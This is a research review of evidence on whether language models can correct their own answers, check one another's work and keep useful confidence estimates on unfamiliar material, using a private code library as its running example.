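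Whether reconsidering helps depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils. If a model is right on a share $p$ of questions, repairs a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - ph.$$

GPT-4 answers 95.5% of school mathematics questions correctly, so changing 4.7% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the benefit of fixing all the answers it got wrong. An accurate model therefore has little to gain from checking its answers again unless it rarely changes a right one. An assistant that is right 45% of the time on a private library has more room to improve, but it can fix a wrong call only if it has information about the right one.

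Huang and colleagues also found simpler explanations for some reported successes. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions over two rounds, they produced nine responses and reached 83.0% on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score on a writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. With fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

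### Checking puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems that an ordinary program can check without error. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the task is to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with unrelated words for the actions and conditions. For example, a move might be called "succumb" and require the condition "pain".

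GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with all the earlier attempts and criticisms in its context, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an exact program checked the solutions instead. The researchers also tried repeating the original question up to 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

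| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies "right" or "wrong" | Fresh attempts, checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Checking by the program helped in every domain, but self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. New attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts with it, so most of the gain came from being able to identify a correct answer. More detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first mistake in each plan raised accuracy to 87%.

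The researchers then measured GPT-4's checks on a larger set of proposed solutions. It rejected 96% of valid colourings and 97% of valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, compared with 21% of valid Game of 24 solutions and 15% of valid Blocksworld plans. It accepted fairly few wrong solutions, from 0.5% in Mystery Blocksworld to 19% in Blocksworld. In colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 therefore failed mostly by rejecting good answers and then producing worse ones. This differs from the fault that worries the programmer, whose assistant approves functions that don't exist.

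Mystery Blocksworld, the closest of the four to a bespoke domain, changes the vocabulary of Blocksworld but not which plans work. GPT-4's answers and checks both depended on the familiar words. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 40% in ordinary Blocksworld to 4% in the renamed version, and the share of valid plans it accepted fell from 85% to 3%.

The Game of 24 result is lower than the filtering formula predicts. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so about 29% of the solutions it accepted should have been correct if all the puzzles were equally hard, but the loop solved only 3% of the puzzles. Perhaps GPT-4 was worse at spotting its own mistakes than the mistakes in the larger test, or perhaps the growing record of failed attempts made later attempts worse. Stechly and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

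### Letting the model propose and a program decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that checking a solution is not necessarily easier for a language model than finding one. Checking is easier for programs that search for a solution step by step. But if a language model mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, they say, the difficulty of the search is irrelevant, and the model will check well only if that data contained examples of people correcting mistakes. Song and colleagues explained in a similar way why smaller models failed to check sudoku.

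Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, leaves decisions about correctness to outside checkers:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. It translates the plan into the formats that the checkers need.
3. Each checker tests one requirement, such as the order of the steps, the budget or the time available.
4. A controller collects the objections and puts them into the next prompt.
5. The loop ends when every checker of correctness accepts the plan.

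The model can still judge style and help draft the rules that the checkers apply. A human expert approves those rules once for each domain, because a wrong rule would reintroduce the model's blind spot.

When a program checked the model's plans, accuracy reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery-planning problem within 15 rounds. On a set of travel-planning tasks where GPT-3.5 had succeeded 0.7% of the time, the method raised its success rate about sixfold, to only about 4%. In Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy stayed near 10%, because a checker can't accept a good plan that the model never proposes.

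A programmer using the private library can already catch a call to a nonexistent function by running the code. But code that uses the company's `merge` incorrectly may run without an error and return the wrong rows. Someone who knows the rule for `merge` has to write a test to catch that mistake.

Chen, Wang and Qu report in their survey that almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, and that work on unaided self-correction has become rare. They add that having a model review its own draft still helps somewhat when it can check the draft against explicit requirements, such as a word limit. They also describe a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency and style more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

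### Errors that repeat

Majority voting and semantic entropy rely on a model's mistakes varying from one sample to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. On trivia and science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

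They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) self-check | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

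Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. The self-check is more informative because it doesn't use agreement. It was still worse on these errors for all four models tested, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75. The same models therefore tended to repeat an error and to miss it when checking, as the critics would expect. But most of the scores are clearly above chance, so the self-check only partly shares the models' blind spots.

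A large share of the answers a model gives consistently can be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models the same graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall and less consistent. GPT-4.1 was not told to reason before answering, which may have hurt its results. In a separate comparison, asking mini to reason first reduced its error rate in high-agreement cases from 39% to 28%. Ding found similar overconfidence in an exploratory check of three Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.7.

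Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added a short introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For each certainty measure, they chose the threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of that threshold.

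The models in this experiment had at most 27 billion parameters. The same confident errors appeared under two different introductions far more often than expected by chance. Versions trained to follow instructions were also certain of their errors more often than the base models were.

These errors weaken the case for using a model's confidence to detect its mistakes, but missing knowledge doesn't explain them. The model had the right fact and gave it when the question came without the introduction. Asking the question again on its own might therefore catch errors that a confidence score misses.

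### False claims that a model can recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) provide evidence of this kind in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination snowballs when a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to support it. For example, a model might start its reply by stating that 97 is not a prime number, then justify this by claiming that 97 is 7 times 13. If asked separately what 7 times 13 is, the same model may well answer 91. Zhang and colleagues found that models often identified their supporting claims as false when asked about them separately.

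This is strong evidence against a simple version of the critics' view. A model can make a false claim that it has the knowledge to reject, because the preceding text makes the claim a natural continuation. The evidence also suggests a practical remedy in checking each claim in a new prompt that doesn't contain the original answer.

A separate prompt isn't always enough. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check colourings in a separate prompt, and it still rejected nearly every valid one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews work suggesting that reflection can even strengthen a mistake. A new prompt helps when the model has the relevant knowledge and the earlier text caused its mistake. For the private `merge`, the model would most likely apply the pandas rule again in a new prompt.

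### A second model as the checker

A second model might detect mistakes that a model can't detect in its own answers. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved the detection of self-consistent errors for every model tested. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

Other measurements show much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had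 an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters.

The question format explains some of this difference. Two models that both miss a question with four options will pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. Free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways, and Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model also repeated consistently.

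Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a second model may miss an error. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, 9% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 16.6% do. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share only to 14.5%, while halving the second model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 10.4%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one that merely comes from a different company.

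The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, the first for pairs of open models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. They took each model's judgements from simple classifiers fitted to its internal activity. When the paired models came from different families instead of the same one, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

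Adding many more models doesn't remove the overlap in errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those. That rate is more than twice the one predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. However, it is based on only 17 problems, and the answer key may be wrong for a few of them.

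Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models acting as judges can favour text they generated themselves. This would matter when a model had to choose between its own code and a colleague's correction, because only the colleague knows the local rule.

### What training has changed

Many of the negative results come from models that had little or no training in self-correction. In 2024, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* disputed the conclusion of Huang and colleagues. The same year, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. This method has a model attempt a problem twice and rewards it for improving on the first attempt, which is close to the training on corrections that Kambhampati and colleagues thought would be necessary. SCoRe requires an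 answer key during training but not afterwards.

Current reasoning models go further and often test and revise their work before answering. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right. The physicists had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked again, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

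This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only retrieve approximate matches. The answers weren't public, and the experts who knew the subject best had made mistakes that Astra avoided. The benchmark scores only final answers, so it doesn't show how often Astra caught its own errors rather than being right from the start. Astra could also compare its reasoning with numerical results from the programs it ran, which are a form of outside evidence.

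Without web search, Astra solved 46 of the problems. It wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible.

Some of the other agents' mistakes resemble those made in a misaligned domain. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a relevant paper it found, although the question specified different ones. It didn't make this mistake when it couldn't search the web. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about five dimensions and applied them to a problem in four. In each case the question contained the correct information, and any checks the agent ran didn't reveal the conflict with the paper.

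Researchers have repeated only some of the early tests on newer models. Chen measured shared errors on models from 2026, and Ding ran a small check for repeated errors on Claude Opus 4.7. Neither repeated the self-review experiment of Huang and colleagues or the puzzles of Stechly and colleagues, and Chandra and colleagues set out to measure problem-solving instead. The published figures for the self-review experiment and the puzzles, and for the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found in models with the right knowledge, come from systems released in 2024 or earlier. An agent like Astra would probably find graph colouring easy to check, because it can write the checking program itself, but to write a test for the company's `merge` it would first have to find out what the function does.

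## Whether confidence carries over to unfamiliar domains

A programmer who can't yet write that test might rely on the assistant's confidence instead. Suppose they have used the assistant with pandas for a year, have learned that its high-confidence answers are usually right, and now want to apply the same rule to the company's library. The assistant will probably be less accurate there, and if it is, its confidence can be unreliable in three ways.

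### Three ways for confidence to fail

Suppose the assistant gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and 60% to the other half. On pandas, both figures match how often the answers are right. The table compares this with three possible results on the private library, each with 40 right answers out of 100.

| Library | Right among 50 answers at 90% | Right among 50 answers at 60% | ECE | AUROC |
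|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Private, confidence too high throughout | 30 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Private, ranking lost | 20 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Private, ranking reversed | 10 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The calibration error is the same in all three private cases, so it can't tell the programmer which one they are in. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which someone grades a sample of answers and fits a curve that converts old confidence into new. Platt scaling, for example, fits the numbers $a$ and $b$ in

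$$g(s) = \sigma(as + b),$$

where $s$ is the old score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

The curve works well if confidence is merely too high throughout. It turns 90% into 60% and 60% into 20%, and the programmer can again tell better answers from worse ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best available curve gives every answer 40%. The same happens if the more confident answers are less often correct, unless someone notices the reversal and fits a decreasing curve. That curve would ruin the ranking on pandas.

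Even the correction that worked requires graded answers from the private library. A correction curve fitted on pandas answers would change nothing, because the model's confidence scores for pandas were already accurate.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Models are often overconfident on hard material because their confidence changes too little with difficulty. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* measured this with a task called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

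The 11 models stated an average confidence of 34.2% for guesses within one year, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by only 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. A model whose confidence rises about half as much as its accuracy must be overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones, or both. Psychologists have known about this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and therefore stays closer to its average.

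Overconfidence rises with difficulty much more steeply in some models than in others. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls enough to match the added difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it barely changes. Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%, had a slope of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six ordinary chat models 0.73.

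The result for reasoning models is encouraging, but the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, since a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A question about the company's `merge`, however, looks exactly as easy as the same question about pandas. The researchers also compared five other sets of questions and found overconfidence on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfidence on science trivia. They compared the difficulty of these sets after seeing the results, so this evidence is weaker than LifeEval's.

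Fine-tuning can produce the same failure. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked models during training, including Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on school science questions. Calibration error was lowest at an early stage, and further training made calibration much worse while raising accuracy only slightly. A company that trains an assistant on its own documentation for too long could therefore make its confidence scores unusable for only a few more right answers.

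### When the ranking degrades

A confidence score can rank answers well in one domain because it measures something that happens to accompany correctness there. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings to the US financial regulator, then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. The models included BERT, an encoder that labels the words of a text, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that writes a list of names in JSON, a format full of brackets and quotation marks. The table gives the AUROCs for separating correct names from wrong ones.

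| Signal | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, probability of its labels | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, probability of the name alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The confidence signals that worked best on filings had the largest drop in performance in unfamiliar domains. Zheng and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the drop in Qwen. Once the model has learned the output format, it gives the brackets and quotation marks a probability near 1 on any kind of text. These make up most of the output, so the average probability stayed above 0.9 on tweets even when the names were wrong. The probability of the name alone excludes this punctuation, and its performance dropped less.

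BERT's confidence scores lost most of their ability to distinguish right names from wrong ones in the news, but its calibration error did not reveal this. The error was 0.10 on filings and 0.07 on news, although only 39% of the names BERT marked in the news were right. Its average confidence must therefore have fallen to within about 7 points of 39%, which means BERT had become suitably less confident about the news as a whole.

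These losses matter to anyone who wants to accept confident answers automatically and check the rest. On filings, 34% of Qwen's sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence in the names. On news, the error rate fell from 59% to between 15% and 25% when the model answered only a small share of the sentences. About 95% of the tweets contained an error, and no signal could identify a useful group of correct ones. The models were tiny by current standards. A version with 1.5 billion parameters made fewer errors, but its whole-output probability was still much less able to rank answers outside filings.

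Larger models show a similar loss in medicine. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that look up documents only when their measured confidence is low. It tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without documents, and measured confidence mainly by the gap in probability between the model's two most likely options.

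| Questions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

On the specialist questions, where looking up documents helped most, the model's confidence barely predicted which answers were right. The best of five corrections for the change of domain reached an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. The best confidence threshold for deciding when to look up documents was one that meant looking them up for every question.

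Some of this collapse may come from the format. The specialist questions have ten options, so a model that only guesses gets 10% right, and nothing can predict which guesses will be lucky. Suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{10} = 0.148,$$

which gives $k = 0.053$. Only 36% of the right answers would reflect knowledge. Even a signal that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would then have an AUROC of $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. The measured 0.51 is well below this, but the fall from 0.78 overstates how much worse the signal became.

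Guessing explains much less of the result for newer models. GLM-5.1 answered 45% of the specialist questions correctly, so by the same reasoning a perfect signal could have reached an AUROC of 0.93. Its stated confidence reached 0.54, compared with 0.84 on the licensing exam. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 0.82 to 0.53, and Qwen3.7-Plus from 0.87 to 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were already near chance on the licensing exam, so their AUROC had little room to fall. Each figure comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 0.04, much smaller than the drops of 0.26 to 0.30.

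### When the most confident answers are the worst

In the financial tests, more agreement among Qwen's samples meant higher accuracy on filings. On news and tweets, accuracy rose with agreement only up to a point, and the names with the most agreement were correct less often than those with slightly less. The overall calibration error was only 0.10 to 0.12, which concealed this failure among the names that an automatic rule would accept without review.

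The medical study may show a more general reversal. On a subset of 200 specialist questions, four of the five signals, including stated confidence, had an AUROC of about 0.39, and the fifth, agreement among samples, had 0.52. If about 15% of these answers were right, as in the full set, the standard error is about 0.06, so 0.39 is not far outside what chance could produce. The researchers also report 0.45 and 0.51 for one of the same signals in other comparisons. The study gives good evidence that the signals lost all ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and a reversal is possible.

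A model can be more confident where it is less accurate when a question resembles a familiar one but has a different answer, because the same strong habit produces both the wrong answer and the high confidence. On a question that resembles nothing in training, the model is unsure and occasionally right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on problems from a graduate economics exam with misleading details added. The details lowered scores most on the problems that the models rated as easy. This may be partly because a misleading detail can't lower a model's score on a problem that it already fails. The ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise had little relation to the models' success.

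The programmer should expect this with `merge`. The earlier experiment on made-up company vocabulary supports this, because when familiar words had a new local meaning, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Reversing the confidence scores isn't a general solution. When She, Deng and colleagues tried it, the AUROC on the licensing exam fell from 0.78 to 0.22. In a private library that contains both `iscontain` and `merge`, the programmer would need to know which functions have misleading names before deciding which scores to reverse, and a programmer who knows that can tell the assistant directly.

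### Rare languages, law and medicine

Researchers seldom have access to a company's private material, so they use public material that is rare or specialised. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Scala and Elixir are much less common in public code than Python. The models had to cite sources for factual claims, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. An automated judge looked up the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. For code, it checked whether every package, function and argument existed.

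The table gives hallucination rates from February 2026. For code, the rate is the share of responses with at least one invented item. For the other subjects, it is the share of individual claims that are hallucinated.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
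| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Newer models have replaced both models, and the judge is imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The error rates will probably change more than the kinds of error. Models invented function calls more often than packages or imports. The researchers suggest this is because names appear many times on the web, while the details of what a function does may appear only in its documentation. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or nonexistent research paper in 7% of claims, but 30% of its claims lacked support in the source.

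A separate test of 350 short questions compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. A real item leaves a few traces in the training data, which may be enough to prompt a guess. If so, an in-house procedure that loosely follows an industry standard should be riskier to ask about than an invented name like `iscontain`.

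HalluHard measures how often models make things up but doesn't record their confidence. The packages, court cases and guidelines it covers are public, so a search engine can find them. It is a good stand-in for private facts in how scarce its information is, but it can't show how models behave when no public source exists or when the public source gives the wrong rule.

### Agents forecasting their own success

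A programmer who gives a coding agent a whole task needs a single forecast that covers many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to real software projects. A typical solution changed 107 lines in four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. It could read the project but couldn't run anything. In a third version, the researchers told it to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

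| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after reading the code | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading | AUROC after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every model was far too confident, and none ranked its attempts well. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the three AUROC columns could be due to chance, but surprisingly, seeing the finished code didn't help. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing tidy, plausible code, it estimated 82%, but the code failed.

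For the forecasts GPT-5.2 Codex made after reading the code, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but couldn't improve the AUROC of 0.58. With such a weak ranking, most of the recalibrated forecasts were probably close to the average success rate of 35%, and so too similar to help a manager choose which changes to review.

Asking several models wouldn't have made the predictions reliable, because the models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When they searched for bugs, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

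SWE-bench Pro is probably the closest of these tests to a company's codebase, because the agent has to work with a large project's own conventions. But qutebrowser, the browser in the dark-mode task, is open source, and a model may have seen earlier versions of it in training. The assessing agents also couldn't run the project's tests, whereas a programmer's assistant usually can.

### Training confidence to carry over

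Most of the models above had no special training in judging their answers. In earlier experiments, such training partly carried over to other questions. P(IK) trained on trivia kept some ability to rank other questions, and RLCR halved the calibration error on question sets it had not trained on. Newer methods are meant to improve this transfer.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how many agreed. They then calculated how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. If nine out of ten answers agree, and such answers are right 70% of the time, the target is about 70%. In a second exercise, the model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

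They trained GPT-4.1 mini on trivia, school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions, then tested its stated confidence on three unfamiliar subjects.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC, confidence training | AUROC, both exercises | ECE before | ECE, confidence training | ECE, both exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
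| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The ranking improved on all three, which recalibration cannot do. Calibration improved in medicine and law but became slightly worse on the misconceptions. Variety in the training seems to matter, since doing the comparison exercise on only one of the three subjects gave little or no benefit on the others. Llama 3.1 70B also stated its confidence better after both exercises, but it was worse at comparing unfamiliar questions than after the comparison exercise alone.

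Steyvers and colleagues also tried using the raw agreement among sampled answers as the training target, without checking it against correct answers. On the training subjects, the AUROC stayed about the same, but the calibration error rose by 0.27. Ungraded samples were therefore enough to teach the model which answers were more likely to be correct, but accurate percentages required graded answers. A company with many questions and no answer key could use ungraded samples to teach this ranking if agreement were a reliable sign of correctness on its questions. It may not be, because a model may well give the same wrong answer ten times about a function like `merge`.

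*CALIBER* trains a model to give two confidences, one before it starts reasoning and one after it has answered. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these are estimates of different things. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a problem. Afterwards, it can judge a particular solution. If $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{C}$ is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that are right, the reward is

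$$R = C + F + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \bar{C})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - C)^2\bigr],$$

where $F$ is 1 if the response has the required format.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested the second confidence on other subjects. The table compares CALIBER with the same models trained only to answer correctly. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts.

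| Model and test | ECE, correctness only | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 7B, trivia | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 30B, trivia | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The results for the 30-billion-parameter model are the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn from mathematics how to judge its answers to quite different questions. Swapping the targets of the two confidences raised this model's calibration error by 0.12 to 0.15 on all three tests, so matching each confidence to its own target seems to matter. The smaller model's gain on GPQA is less impressive than it looks, because its AUROC was already 0.58 before either kind of training.

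SimpleQA is the most relevant of the three for a private domain, because both models knew very few of the answers and were right only about 5% of the time. The larger model had an ECE of 0.40, so its confidence probably still averaged around 45%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but much less well than on trivia.

Low calibration error alone would have been misleading here too. In the same study, a simplified version of a rival method, which gives only a confidence before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with the larger model. Its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance, so its confidence was apparently close to its average accuracy on nearly every problem.

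### Adapting when the questions change

*SECL* adjusts confidence while the model is in use and needs no graded answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, rely on the observation that a model's true-or-false check is often better calibrated than its stated confidence. SECL uses the check to correct the stated confidence:

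1. It tracks how spread out the model's token probabilities are. A lasting rise suggests that the questions have changed and starts a round of 50 questions.
2. For each question, the original model checks its own answer and several alternatives. SECL compares the results, because a model tends to approve almost any answer it sees.
3. If the check $c^*$ and the stated confidence $c$ differ clearly, SECL trains a small set of added weights to move the confidence part of the way, towards

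$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c,\, -0.15,\, 0.15).$$

The clip function limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction, so the target stays within 7.5 percentage points of the current confidence. The researchers tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions that moved from school mathematics to general knowledge, science and popular misconceptions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL | AUROC of the self-check |
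|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

SECL greatly reduced overconfidence without labels, which ordinary recalibration needs. But three of the four models became worse at ranking their answers, and the self-check used as the teacher ranked them better in every case. Reversing the order of the subjects also reduced the benefit, most of all for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE fell only to 0.189.

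SECL's results depend on the signal used as its teacher. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with agreement among ten samples, the smaller Llama model's calibration error rose to 0.432, much higher than before training. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the self-check was no better than the stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement.

SECL could fail on the `merge` problem in two ways. Questions about a familiar-looking function may not spread out the token probabilities, so a round might never start. If one does start, the self-check will probably favour the pandas rule and could push confidence in the wrong answers even higher.

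### What would settle the question

None of these studies measured confidence on a company's unpublished code or rules. They also don't show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty weakens confidence. The specialist medical questions were rarer and much harder than those on the licensing exam, while LifeEval changed only the difficulty. A decisive test would compare private and public tasks that the model solves equally often.

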